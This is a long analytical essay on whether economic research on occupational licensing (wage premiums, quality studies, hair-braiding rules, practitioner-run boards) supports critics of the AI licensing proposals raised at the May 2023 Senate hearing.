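# Occupational licensing research as an argument against licensing AI developers

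## What a license is, and the 2023 proposal to require one for AI

An occupational license is government permission that a person must have to do a given job, and getting one usually requires training and an exam. About one in four US jobs requires a license, from barber to lawyer, according to Marketplace's *AI pressures professions to accept artificial expertise* (2025). Steven Davis, an economist at the Hoover Institution, notes (2026) that licensing has spread a great deal over the past 60 years and has become more onerous in many occupations. Many economists who study licensing have concluded that it raises prices and keeps newcomers out, often with little measured gain in quality.

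In May 2023, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, asked the US Senate to consider licenses for powerful AI. Some of his critics responded with research on occupational licensing, arguing that the effects of licenses were already well known.

### Licenses and their neighbors

The word "license" covers several arrangements. An occupational license belongs to a person, so a barber who changes shops keeps it. A business license belongs to a firm or establishment. A bar, for example, needs one to sell liquor, whoever serves the drinks. Product approval is government permission to sell or release a particular product. The standard American example is a new drug, which its maker may not sell until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed the evidence that it is safe and effective.

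Certification and registration are milder rules than licensing, and neither keeps anyone out of an occupation for lack of skill. Certification reserves a job title for people who meet a standard but lets others do the work. In Virginia, for example, anyone may design interiors, but only people who meet the state's requirements may use the title "certified interior designer". Registration requires people to notify the state that they are practicing but does not test their competence. Pennsylvania, for example, requires home-improvement contractors to register with the attorney general.

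### Protecting buyers, or protecting sellers

One argument for licensing starts with buyers who cannot judge the quality of what they are buying. George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) illustrated the problem with used cars, and his numbers also apply to an occupation. Suppose that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, that a seller will supply work of quality *q* for no less than *q* dollars, and that a buyer values it at 1.5*q* dollars. Every sale could then benefit both sides, but buyers know only the average quality on offer. At a price of *p* dollars, only sellers whose quality is below *p* offer work, so the average quality is *p*/2. That is worth 0.75*p* dollars to a buyer, which is less than the price. The same is true at any price, so nobody buys.

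If the state bars everyone whose quality is below 2/3, all the remaining sellers are willing to work at a price of 2. Their average quality is 4/3, which is worth exactly 2 to a buyer, so the market works again for everyone above the minimum. Akerlof counted the licensing of doctors, lawyers and barbers among the institutions that counter the problem. Hayne Leland worked out the theory of such minimum standards in *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979), and found the case for them strongest where buyers are very sensitive to quality and extra quality costs little to provide.

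Leland also warned that a profession that sets its own floor will probably set it too high, because the sellers who still qualify can gain from a higher one. In the same toy market, raising the floor from 2/3 to 1 excludes a quarter of the sellers who had qualified and raises the average value of a job to a buyer to 2.25. If there are enough buyers, the remaining sellers can charge more for the same work.

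A second group of economists saw licensing as protection for the trade itself. Milton Friedman, in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), pointed out that the people who press legislatures for a licensing law are usually members of the trade and seldom cheated customers. If buyers lacked information, he argued, certification would supply it and still let them hire someone cheaper and uncertified. George Stigler generalized the point in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and shapes it for its own benefit, and that control over the entry of rivals is one of the main things it wants from the state. This is usually called regulatory capture, the shaping of rules or regulators to serve the regulated industry at the public's expense. It benefits incumbents, the workers or firms already in a market when the government makes the rule.

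Both accounts can be true of the same license. Prices will probably rise under either one, but buyers should get better work in return only under Akerlof's and Leland's account. This is why so many later researchers have tried to measure quality.

### The hearing of May 16, 2023

Altman made his proposal to the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the hearing, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was the ranking member. The other witnesses were Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a persistent critic of the AI companies. The official transcript is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

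Altman began cautiously, saying the government "might consider a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for the development and release of models above a threshold of capabilities. He was more cautious still in the written version, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), where he asked for "licensing or registration requirements", which leaves open whether the government could refuse anyone permission.

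When John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, demanded specific rules, Altman said he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can take the license away. Models would have to pass specific tests before release (one example was whether a model can copy itself and escape), and outside experts would audit the results. Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked which models the law would cover. Altman replied that the easiest threshold to set would be the amount of computing power that goes into a model, but he preferred one based on capabilities, such as the power to manipulate people's beliefs or to help create novel biological agents. He told Mazie Hirono of Hawaii that he wanted the scheme for much more powerful future systems, not for what models could do at the time.

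Marcus wanted something closer to drug regulation. He said a company should have to make a safety case to outside scientists and show that the benefits outweigh the harms before it offers a system to 100 million people, and that an agency should be able to recall the product later. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, preferred a comparison to nuclear power, where nobody can build a plant without a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Peter Welch of Vermont made a similar point about reactors, and Altman called it "a great analogy". Montgomery, the dissenter, wanted rules for particular uses of AI and saw no need for a new agency, though she granted Graham that some tools might "potentially" need a license.

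Both witnesses and senators at the hearing raised the objection that licensing could favor incumbents. When Welch asked what could go wrong with an agency, Altman said it might impose a burden that a company like OpenAI could handle and a smaller one could not. He said the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. Marcus cited regulatory capture, and feared rules that only look like action while "we just keep out the little players". Hawley said agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", and that he would rather let people who suffer harm sue the companies. Blumenthal warned that rules can help big firms get bigger, and that the companies' scientists would outmaneuver an agency without its own expertise.

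Cory Booker of New Jersey asked about corporate concentration, and Altman answered that only a small number of companies would be able to train the leading models anyway, because of the resources required. By his account, the market would be concentrated with or without a license. He also saw an advantage in having fewer firms to watch.

In nearly three hours of testimony, the senators and witnesses compared AI with reactors, drugs, cars and railroads, but none of them compared AI developers with barbers or dentists.

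### What the license would attach to

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), published that summer, is the most careful treatment of the idea. It deals with frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable ones available. The paper's own definition adds that these models could pose severe risks to public safety. Several of the 24 authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, which is relevant to readers who share Stigler's suspicion that industries shape regulation for their own benefit.

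The 2023 proposal describes two licenses. A developer would need a deployment license to release a new frontier model widely, and would get and keep it by showing compliance with safety standards, much as a drug company must test a drug before selling it. A developer would need a development license before training a model. To hold one, it might have to protect its models against theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks of each new training run. The proposal includes this license because a model can do damage before release. Thieves can steal it, staff may already be using it internally, and some developers may never intend to release it. The paper cites two precedents: experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate before anyone may test them, and the federal program that controls who may possess dangerous pathogens and toxins.

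By the definitions above, a license to deploy a model is product approval. A license to develop one looks more like a business license, although Anderljung and colleagues note that the government could license the activity or the entity at either stage. Neither is an occupational license. Sharma's *Setting a Higher Bar* (2023) separately proposed licensing individual AI engineers.

Anderljung and colleagues proposed licensing only for the highest-risk activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and lighter measures seem inadequate. They thought that requiring licenses for the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk. They also accepted that regulation can strengthen incumbents even when the regulator is competent. To counter this, they proposed subsidizing smaller developers, including a wide range of interest groups in rulemaking, and imposing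 waiting periods before a regulator's staff can work for companies they oversaw. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) extended the scheme to a third stage, the data centers where training happens. Microsoft would need a license for its computing clusters, and OpenAI would need one license to train a model there and another to deploy it. Smith, a RAND Corporation analyst who favored considering such a regime, conceded that overbroad rules could lock in the dominance of a few companies.

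In early September 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley announced a bipartisan framework for an AI law, despite Hawley's doubts about agencies. Congress got no further than this outline. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, lists the framework's five pillars as a licensing regime under an independent oversight body, legal accountability for harms, national security, transparency, and protection for consumers and children. According to Crowell's *Oversight of AI*, the body could audit companies that apply for licenses. The plan also included the lawsuits Hawley favored.

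The senators proposed licensing a wider range of models than Altman had. DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or "high risk" AI models* (2023) quotes their wording, which covered "sophisticated general purpose AI models (e.g. GPT-4)" as well as models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. GPT-4 was already on the market. Even lawyers were unsure what to call the requirement. Akin Gump's *Sens. Richard Blumenthal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023) describes companies that must "register". If the body could reject an applicant, the requirement was a license, and because the applicant was a company, it was a business license. AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), an entry in a database of AI legislation, lists the framework as proposed but not enacted. Federal control over AI releases came instead through the 2026 measures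 that Fortune (2026) described as an ad hoc licensing regime.

### Who answered with occupational licensing

On the day of the hearing, a National Review post titled *Occupational Licensing for AI* compared licensing AI developers to licensing trades. The author observed that Altman had developed ChatGPT under no constraints and presumably wanted it to stay on top, and wrote that "occupational licensing is a great way to block competition". The post likened him to the many successful practitioners who have asked for stricter requirements on new entrants.

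FOX Business' *Should AI development require a license?* reported that Patrick Hedger, executive director of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, tweeted "another stupid occupational license just dropped". Hedger allowed that Altman's intentions might be noble but thought this made little difference, because companies the size of IBM can comply with a licensing regime and would take advantage of one. In the same report, Altman clarified that "regulatory capture is bad" and that the rules should leave models below the threshold alone.

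Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, went into more detail the next day on a radio show from The Federalist. He said talk of licensing had alarmed people who knew what barriers occupational licensing can create. He called licensing a "pit of cronyism waiting to happen" and one of the best ways for incumbents to stay on top without competing. He was predicting this effect, not accusing Altman of wanting it. He also worried about the many people who could build a model with a computer and a good graphics card. The threshold Altman described would have exempted nearly all of them, so that worry fits a broader license than his.

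The occupational comparison went little further than this in 2023, and the longer critiques drew on other evidence. The R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*, which Chilson wrote with Adam Thierer, never mentions occupational licensing. It argues that AI has too many uses for any one agency to be expert in them all, and that regulators of a single industry are the most likely to be captured, because incumbents who help write the first rules can use them to raise their rivals' costs. Americans for Prosperity's *Congress should not create Sam Altman's regulatory moat for AI* also argues from compliance costs, and adds that a startup might choose to stay small to remain under the threshold.

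Reason's *OpenAI Chief Sam Altman Wants an FDA-Style Agency for Artificial Intelligence* responded to the witnesses' own comparisons to the NRC and the FDA. It said the NRC has regulated nuclear power "to near death" and blamed the FDA for the 12 to 15 years a new drug takes to get from the lab to the patient. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* compared AI with the airwaves, which governments license because they are scarce, and pointed out that freely available open-source models are not scarce.

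These are different arguments, and they need different evidence. The long wait for a new drug is a fact about product approval, and research on barbers neither supports nor weakens it. Nor can the history of the NRC show whether licensing a trade enriches the people already in it. A critic who invokes occupational licensing is relying on a particular body of research, and has to explain why it applies to companies that train AI models. In 2023 none of them did so at any length, and none set the argument out in full. Reconstructed from their remarks, it runs:

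1. Occupational licensing raises prices and blocks entry for little gain in quality, as the economist Morris Kleiner and others have found.
2. It does so because incumbents seek licenses and shape them, as when states made hair braiders qualify as cosmetologists.
3. Licensing AI developers is alike in the respects that matter.

Therefore, a license for AI developers would entrench the leading firms without making AI much safer.

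## What occupational licensing does to wages, prices and quality

The critics' first premise, that occupational licensing does more harm than good, rests largely on the work of Morris Kleiner. A labor economist at the University of Minnesota, he has studied licensing since the 1980s and co-wrote many of the studies below. Kleiner (2015), in *Our Guild-Ridden Economy*, likened modern licensing to the guilds of preindustrial Europe and proposed replacing some licenses with certification. He wrote that economists have found far more cases in which licensing reduced employment and raised wages and prices than cases in which it made services better or safer.

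### What a license adds to pay

American workers with a license earn about 30 percent more on average than workers without one, according to *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022). But licensed workers are also older and better educated, so economists compare workers with similar backgrounds. The best-known estimate comes from a 2013 paper by Kleiner and Alan Krueger, who used a survey that asked people directly about licenses. Workers with a state license earned about 17 percent more than comparable workers without one. The premium was about 25 percent for workers who also had a federal or local license.

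Later estimates are often lower. Kleiner and two other co-authors found a single-digit percentage wage premium in a larger government survey when they held occupation constant. *Analyzing Occupational Licensing Across Nations* (Hartley and Kleiner, 2026) reports premiums of 6 to 19 percent, depending on the specification.

These figures differ mostly because they come from different comparisons. If an economist compares a nurse with an office manager who has the same schooling, the premium includes everything else that raises nurses' pay, such as night shifts. Comparing nurses only with other nurses removes those factors, but hardly any nurse works legally without a license, so the comparison depends on who answers the survey correctly. Only 66 percent of licensed practical nurses reported having a license in the government's survey, though all of them need one. Such mistakes put licensed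 workers in the unlicensed group and make the premium look smaller than it is.

Even an exact premium would not settle whether licensing is worthwhile, because pay can rise whether a license protects buyers or sellers.

### Comparing states that disagree

Every state licenses doctors and none licenses waiters, but states disagree about hundreds of other jobs. For example, carpenters need a license in half the states, commercial fishers in 43, and loggers in two (Clement 2020, *The (negative) value of a job license*). Jobs that some states license and others do not are called marginal occupations.

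Kleiner and Evan Soltas, then a doctoral student at MIT, used the disagreement to estimate what a license does. Using 2015 through 2018 data on about 625,000 workers from the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey, they calculated the share of workers in each occupation and state who held a government license. They then compared workers across both states and occupations. Texas licenses opticians, for example, and Louisiana does not. To use invented figures, suppose that opticians earn 20 percent more in Texas than in Louisiana, and that people in other occupations earn 5 percent more there. The license would then account for the remaining 15 percentage points. The regression does this for all the states and occupations at once, and adjusts for age, sex, race and other traits that a license cannot change.

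By one estimate, moving an occupation from wholly unlicensed to wholly licensed raises hourly wages by 15 percent and hours per worker by 3 percent, and cuts the number of people in the occupation by 29 percent. Among workers aged 25 or under, employment falls by 48 percent. This is the best evidence for the critics' argument that licensing keeps newcomers out.

The wage estimate stays between 12 and 17 percent when Kleiner and Soltas vary their method, but the employment estimate is less stable. Most of the alternatives put the fall in employment between 18 and 32 percent, but when they compared each occupation only with similar ones in the same state, it shrank to 8 percent and was no longer statistically significant. Survey mistakes also exaggerate the effects in this method. Kleiner and Soltas think their estimates are modestly too high, and that fully correcting for misreporting would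 shrink them by at most 30 percent. They also concede that they do not entirely understand why some states license a given trade and others don't. If states tended to license trades that were already small and well paid, part of the apparent effect would have been there before the law.

*How State Occupational Licenses Affect Jobs and Salaries* is a working paper from the Mercatus Center, a George Mason University research center that generally favors lighter regulation. In it, Makridis and McLaughlin (2024) measured how much regulation each occupation faces by counting words such as "shall" and "must" in state rules from 2017 to 2022. Comparing occupations within the same state and year, they found that 10 percent more restrictions led to 3.3 percent higher hourly wages and 4.4 percent lower employment, mostly in low-wage jobs.

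The direction matches what Kleiner and Soltas found, but the size is hard to take literally. Makridis and McLaughlin also report that restrictions nearly tripled after 2019. If the 3.3 percent held for changes that large, wages in an occupation whose restrictions tripled would have risen by more than 40 percent relative to wages in other occupations. A word count probably picks up a lot of rewriting that doesn't make a job harder to enter.

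### Who loses, and how much

Kleiner and Soltas judge whether licensing leaves people better or worse off by looking at what workers and buyers do. They estimate that getting a license takes a typical worker about 1.4 years of training and delay, worth around 11 percent of lifetime income. Fewer people enter an occupation when it is licensed, so the increase in pay must not fully make up for this loss. By their calculation, it makes up for about 60 percent. Buyers seem to spend slightly less in total on the service when it is licensed. They would spend more if they valued the better work at more than the increase in price.

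Kleiner and Soltas express the result as a share of the occupation's surplus, which is what society would lose if the government banned the occupation altogether. Workers' loss is the fall in employment divided by 3, a figure the authors chose from earlier research on how readily people change occupations. Buyers' loss is the fall in total spending multiplied by 0.6, a factor that depends mainly on how easily they can switch to other services. The published losses imply that employment falls by about 24 percent (a little less than the headline figure) and spending by about 6 percent. So:

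- workers lose 24 ÷ 3, or about 8 percent of the surplus;
- buyers lose 6 × 0.6, or about 3.5 percent.

The total is about 12 percent, of which workers bear 70 percent and consumers 30 percent. It depends on the two borrowed figures, and ranges from 8 to 22 percent across the values the authors consider plausible.

Suppose a service costs consumers $100 in a state that doesn't license it and $115 in a state that does. They get better work in the licensed state, but they value the improvement at only $12, or 80 percent of the extra $15, so each is $3 worse off. These prices are illustrative and assume that the whole 15 percent rise in wages is passed on to consumers. The study's own estimate is that prices rise by 2.9 percent after adjusting for quality, with a margin of error that includes zero.

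The loss to workers is therefore much better established than the loss to buyers. This fits poorly with the usual account, in which a trade enriches itself at its customers' expense. It also raises the question of why workers would lobby for a rule that harms them. Kleiner and Soltas point to grandfathering, which exempts people already in the trade from some or all of the new requirements. These existing workers collect the higher wages, while later entrants bear the cost of the training.

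Kleiner reports estimates that licensing could mean up to 2.85 million fewer jobs and cost consumers $203 billion a year. He also reports an estimated loss of output of about 0.1 percent of annual consumption, which is a small fraction of the $203 billion. The two estimates are compatible because most of the $203 billion moves from customers to licensed workers. That transfer may be unfair, but it is not a loss to society as a whole, so a critic who quotes $203 billion as the net cost of licensing overstates that cost.

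### Whether the work gets better

Studies of individual occupations measure prices and quality directly, and most find that licensing raises prices. *The Effects of Occupational Licensure on Competition, Consumers, and the Workforce* (McLaughlin, Mitchell and Philpot, 2017) describes a Mercatus review of 19 studies, all of which found that licensing raised prices. For example, optometry licensing added 5 to 13 percent to the price of eye care, and licensing dental hygienists and assistants added 7 to 11 percent to the price of a dental visit. A 2015 Obama administration review found significantly higher prices in 9 of 11 studies.

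Mercatus also reviewed 19 findings on quality. Three were positive, four were negative, and the other 12 were neutral, mixed or unclear. McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that licensing screens out some bad practitioners but also weakens competition and raises prices, which leads some people to do the job themselves, and that these two effects roughly cancel out. One study they cite linked stricter rules for electricians to fewer electricians, and fewer electricians to more accidental electrocutions.

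The tally of 19 quality studies is weaker evidence than it looks. The newest study dates from 2008, and five, going by their titles, are mainly about advertising by optometrists, lawyers or pharmacies. A ban on advertising differs from a licensing requirement. A more recent list of 29 studies comes from the Institute for Justice, a law firm that challenges licensing laws in court. Five of those studies found that licensing improved quality, three that it lowered quality, 12 that it had no effect, and nine that the effects were mixed. These results are similar to the earlier tally, but the measures of quality are often weak. One study used flight delays to assess a law meant to make airline pilots safer. Another used Yelp ratings, which might reveal a careless barber but would seldom reveal a rare disaster.

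A few studies deserve more weight than they get in a tally. One is Kleiner and Robert Kudrle's 2000 study of dentistry. Every state licenses dentists, but some make the exam much harder to pass than others. Kleiner and Kudrle examined the dental records of new Air Force recruits, who had grown up under different states' rules, and found that recruits from the strict states had no better teeth. Basic dental services cost more in those states.

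In 2016 Kleiner and three co-authors studied nurse practitioners, who have more training than ordinary nurses and can do some of a doctor's work. Some states let them practice and prescribe on their own, while others require a doctor's involvement. The stricter rules raised the price of a child's routine checkup by 3 to 16 percent, and the authors found no effect on mortality or malpractice.

Chiara Farronato and colleagues (2020) used data from a large online platform where people hire painters, plumbers and other home-improvement workers. The platform showed a worker's license only after verifying it, so the researchers could see whether the same worker won more jobs once customers knew about the license. Knowing about it made little difference to customers, who cared far more about reviews and prices. Where state licensing rules were stricter, prices were higher and there was less competition,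 but customers were no more satisfied.

Customers usually choose whom they hire, which can distort comparisons between licensed and unlicensed workers. *Occupational Licensing of Uber Drivers* (Hall, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem because Uber sends whichever driver is nearby. It compares licensed and unlicensed drivers around New York City and New Jersey, and drivers in Houston before and after the city dropped its licensing requirement. Neither passengers' ratings nor data on how the drivers drove gave consistent evidence that licensing helped. In Houston, the new drivers did as well as the licensed ones even though they differed markedly in age and experience.

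The clearest evidence of a benefit comes from midwives, whom many American states and cities began to license at different times between 1900 and 1940. D. Mark Anderson and colleagues (2020) compared the change in maternal deaths after these laws with the change in places that did not yet have them, and found that licensing reduced maternal deaths by around 7 percent. Unlike the studies of dentists and nurse practitioners, this one compares licensing with no licensing, and it measures the outcome the laws were meant to prevent.

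Some evidence on teachers is also favorable. Yu's forthcoming article, *The Effects of Occupational Licensing Stringency on the Market for Public School Teachers*, found that stricter requirements between 1991 and 2007 raised the bottom of the range of colleges that secondary school teachers had attended. That is a gain in teachers' credentials, but not necessarily in how much pupils learned.

Licensing can also lead to more deaths. Some states belong to a compact that lets a nurse licensed in one member state work in all the others. Mehta (2026), in *The Mortality Effects of Interstate Licensing Barriers to Mobility*, compared neighboring counties on either side of the compact's borders during the first half of 2020, when COVID-19 created a sudden need for nurses. Deaths per person rose by 6 percent in the counties outside the compact relative to those inside it, or about 14 more deaths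 per 100,000 residents. All registered nurses take the same national exam, so paperwork was the likely cause. A state could remove that barrier by recognizing other states' licenses, without lowering its standards.

The most recent review of the field is Janna Johnson's "Occupational Licensing in the United States", in the Winter 2026 issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. Conversable Economist's *Occupational Licensing US and International* (2026), a post by the journal's longtime managing editor, recommends it as a starting point on the tradeoffs. Miron (2026), in *Freeing Workers to Work*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, cites the review for the blunter claim that the evidence does not support the idea that licensing keeps out low-quality providers. That fairly describes most of the studies above, but the evidence on midwives is an exception.

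### Which occupations the evidence covers

Kleiner and Soltas excluded 32 occupations that every state licenses, and they say their main findings are uninformative about doctors and lawyers. Among occupations that only some states license, they found that buyers valued a license more when more states required one. Extending that trend in both directions, they estimate that a license adds nothing to what buyers will pay in occupations that no state licenses, and about 50 percent in those that every state does. The second figure is large enough to imply that licensing doctors raises welfare.

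It is an extrapolation, and individual occupations vary widely around the trend. Still, it fits with the finding by Carollo, Hicks and colleagues (2025), in *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States*, that states license occupations more widely and earlier when mistakes could do consumers more harm.

The studies of dentists and nurse practitioners do not contradict this. Every state licenses both professions, so the researchers compared strict rules with lenient ones. They showed that the extra strictness had no measurable benefit. Licensing can be worthwhile even when its standards are too high, as Leland expected them to be when a profession sets its own.

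The other big limit is that Kleiner and Soltas measure the benefit of a license by what buyers will pay for it, which requires assuming that the work has no externalities, meaning costs or benefits for people who are neither buyer nor seller. In construction, their example, a careless worker can injure a passerby whose safety the customer is not paying for. They also assume that buyers do not systematically undervalue training. By their estimate, the benefit to outsiders would have to be about as large as the benefit to buyers to reverse their conclusion. They find that implausible for marginal occupations, but they know of no study that isolates such effects.

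The first premise is therefore sound for marginal occupations such as opticians, where licensing probably does more harm than good and would-be workers bear most of the loss. It is probably false for doctors, if the alternative is no license at all. This research cannot show whether the premise holds for work that mainly endangers outsiders, because it measures benefits by what customers are willing to pay.

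## How incumbents shape licensing rules, and the case of hair braiding

The critics' second premise is that licensing has these effects because incumbents seek licensing requirements and shape them. Hair braiding is a standard example. Many states once allowed only trained cosmetologists to braid hair for pay.

### Braiders and cosmetologists

Braiders twist, braid, weave and lock tightly coiled hair, mostly for Black customers, and one head can take two to 16 hours. They don't cut or dye hair, and they use no heat or harsh chemicals. Many learned from relatives as children. *Barriers to Braiding* (Erickson 2016), a report for the Institute for Justice, describes Fatou Diouf, who learned in Senegal and braided hair to pay for university in Tennessee. To work legally, she had to leave university, spend 300 hours in cosmetology school and pay $4,000. The school sometimes had her braid its customers'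 hair and kept the money.

Tennessee had a separate license for braiders, but in July 2016, 16 other states required them to get a full cosmetology license, which took 1,000 to 2,100 hours of training. Those states required three to 19 times as much training for a braider as for an emergency medical technician. Cosmetology schools taught students to cut hair and treat it with chemicals, but rarely to braid it. In the 2016 edition of the standard textbook, the chapter on braiding took up 44 of 1,129 pages.

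Cosmetologists were once on the other side of this kind of dispute. When short bobs came into fashion in the 1920s, only barbers were licensed to cut hair, and they tried to bring hairdressers under their rules. The hairdressers organized and won a separate license in the 1930s. Cosmetology boards later treated braiding as part of cosmetology, which Erickson calls "license creep". Hawaii lawmakers found in *Relating to Natural Hair Braiding* (2026) that braiding was a distinct practice, although officials had read the existing law to cover it.

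Jestina Clayton, who learned to braid hair as a child in Sierra Leone, sued Utah over its requirement of 2,000 hours of cosmetology training, with the Institute for Justice representing her. In *Clayton v. Steinagel* (2012), a federal judge held that applying the rule to her was unconstitutional because the training had so little to do with braiding. Such wins are unusual because courts generally ask only whether an economic regulation has some rational connection to a legitimate purpose, and states nearly always meet that test. A federal appeals court upheld a similar rule in Missouri in 2018, though the legislature replaced it that year.

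Legislatures have made most of the changes since. In 2014, 24 states required braiders to qualify as barbers, cosmetologists or hairstylists. No state does now, and 38 fully exempt braiders from licensing, according to the Institute for Justice's *Braiding*. The Knee Regulatory Research Center's *Untangling Natural Hair Licensing* (2026) counted 18 states and Washington, DC, that still regulated braiders in March, including states that only register them. Since then, Hawaii moved from licensing to registration in June. Alabama stopped requiring braiders to have a license in October, according to the Alabama Board of Cosmetology and Barbering's *Important Law Update*.

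A few states are still adding requirements. In March 2026, Louisiana's cosmetology board discussed raising its requirement for braiders from 500 hours to 600, according to the Pelican Institute's *Braid Against the Machine*. New York and New Jersey now require cosmetology schools to teach the care of textured hair (Higgins 2026, *NJ, NY cosmetology schools to teach twists and turns of Black hair*), so the complaint that schools there ignore Black hair is becoming outdated.

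### Complaints, head counts and Virginia's salons

To find out whether braiders endanger anyone, Erickson collected complaint files for 2006 through 2012 from nine states and Washington, DC, which all licensed or registered braiders separately. Of about 9,700 braiders, 95 (about 1 percent) had a complaint against them. Cosmetology boards filed 77 of the 103 complaints and other license holders filed 24. Only one came from a customer, who reported a hole in the salon's ceiling, water leaks and poor lighting.

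Another 27 complaints were about people braiding without the required license. Across both groups, 88 percent of the complaints were solely about licensing. Six alleged that a customer had suffered a burned scalp or hair loss, and no board verified any of them. An Ohio official wrote of one caller, "She feels they are taking income from those that are licensed."

Complaint files are much better evidence of who complains, and about what, than of safety. Tight braids can cause hair loss, but a customer may not make the connection or think of writing to a cosmetology board. States that don't regulate braiders keep no such files, so Erickson could not compare them with states that do. She also acknowledges that there were too few complaints to test whether stricter rules prevented any. All six injury claims were against people working illegally in New York and Ohio. A supporter of licensing could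 cite that too, although nobody knows how many people were braiding illegally there.

The institute's best-known comparison is between neighboring Mississippi and Louisiana. In 2005 Mississippi replaced its license with registration, which requires braiders to pay $25, post sanitation guidelines and take a self-test. By 2012 it had 1,245 registered braiders. Louisiana, which required 500 hours of training and has a larger Black population, had 32 licensed braiders.

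Chance can't explain a gap that large, but some of it may come from differences in whom each state counted. Louisiana's count of 32 leaves out people who braided illegally and cosmetologists who braided under their own license. Mississippi's total may include people who paid $25 and seldom worked. The figures suggest that Louisiana's rule kept nearly everyone out of the legal trade, but not that Mississippi had 39 times as many people braiding. Training requirements don't fully explain the differences between states either. Across 13 jurisdictions, places with light requirements generally had more braiders relative to their Black population, but South Carolina, which required six hours, had a rate well above Mississippi's.

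The Institute for Justice is also a party to the dispute. It has litigated 14 braiding cases since its first lawsuit, brought for two braiders in Washington, DC. The counts come from state agencies, so its involvement doesn't make them wrong, but it had a reason to publicize the most striking pair of states. Some evidence from outside the dispute points the same way. In a Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis article, *The trade-offs of changing occupational licensing requirements*, Cramer (2026) found that lower requirements for cosmetologists in Wisconsin did not appear to lead to more disciplinary actions.

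Virginia stopped licensing hair braiders in 2012. *Untangling Hair Braider Deregulation in Virginia*, a Mercatus study by Timmons and Konieczny, reports that the number of beauty shops then grew about 7 percent more in Virginia's counties than in neighboring counties across the state line. It also reports that the number of owner-run salons per resident grew by more than 8 percent.

The published version makes both figures less impressive. The 8 percent is just Virginia's growth from 2012 to 2014, and owner-run salons also increased in Kentucky and North Carolina, which still licensed braiders. The 7 percent comes from comparing all of Virginia with the counties just outside it. When Timmons and Konieczny compared only the counties on either side of the border, which are probably the most alike, the difference was not statistically significant. North Carolina had also introduced a 300-hour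 braiding license in 2011, which could have slowed growth there. The data cover every kind of beauty salon, because nobody counts braiding salons separately. The study is consistent with a benefit from deregulation but is not strong evidence of one.

Some braiders want a license. Juan Yates has braided hair in Fairfax County since 2000 and started before Virginia required a license. He says in WVTF's *Hair Braiders No Longer Caught Up in Tangle of Regulation* (2017) that a license gives the customer "more security of sanitation and professionalism". In Maryland in 2015, licensed stylists who were losing business to new braiding salons supported an unsuccessful bill to license braiders. One stylist said it would at least weed out the really bad braiders. Yates and the Maryland stylists may well have cared about quality, but they also stood to gain from fewer rivals.

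### Boards made up of practitioners

A legislature that licenses an occupation usually leaves the details to a board, which writes the rules, decides what work they cover and disciplines people who break them. Rebecca Haw Allensworth, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, examined about 1,800 state boards for *Foxes at the Henhouse* (2017). She found that the law requires 85 percent of them to be made up mostly of people who work in the occupation they regulate.

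There is a sensible reason to put practitioners on licensing boards, since it takes a dentist to judge a root canal. But the same dentist competes with the people the board keeps out. Allensworth sat in on board meetings in Tennessee for *The Licensing Racket* (2025). She found that the board overseeing alarm installers was ten times more likely to act on a complaint about unlicensed work than on one about quality or safety. This is the best evidence that the pattern in Erickson's braiding files also occurs in other occupations.

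North Carolina's dental board shows how a board can extend a license to cover new work. Six of its eight members were practicing dentists elected by other dentists. Dentists in the state began whitening teeth in the 1990s, and salons and mall kiosks later offered the service for less. Dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices and seldom about harm to customers. From 2006 the board sent at least 47 letters telling whitening businesses and their suppliers to stop, although the state's dental law did not mention whitening.

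The Federal Trade Commission charged the board with unlawfully excluding competitors. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled for the commission by six votes to three. States are generally immune from federal antitrust law, but the Court held that a board controlled by active members of the occupation shares this immunity only if the state actively supervises it. The dissenters thought the board was immune because it was a state agency, and noted that states had long put practitioners on such boards. Under the ruling, a state can still keep dentists in charge of the board as long as it reviews what they do.

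Incumbents can also shape a license before any board exists. The Institute for Justice's *Gatekeeping Benefits Gatekeepers* describes how barber unions campaigned for licensing in the late 19th and early 20th centuries. The unions warned of unsanitary barbers, and research suggests they deliberately exaggerated the danger. Their competitors were discount barbers and graduates of the new barber colleges, who had skipped the long apprenticeship under a union member.

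Grandfathering reduces the burden of strict rules on incumbents, and most licensing laws include some form of it, according to Carollo and colleagues. Some laws give incumbents a license automatically, and others let them substitute experience for training or keep working if they pass the exam.

### Who got licensed, and when

Barbers, braiders and tooth whiteners could all be exceptions. Carollo and colleagues cover more than 250 occupations in a paper revised in June 2026. They recorded when each of the 48 contiguous states began to license, certify or register workers in those occupations between 1870 and 2020.

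For nine large professions, including physicians, nurses, accountants and real estate brokers, they also determined when practitioners in each state founded an association. Within five years, the probability that the state regulated the profession rose by over 20 percentage points, and it had not been rising unusually fast beforehand. National associations made no such difference. Civil engineers were an exception. Their national society at first opposed licensing and fought bills in several states, and the founding of their state associations had no detectable effect.

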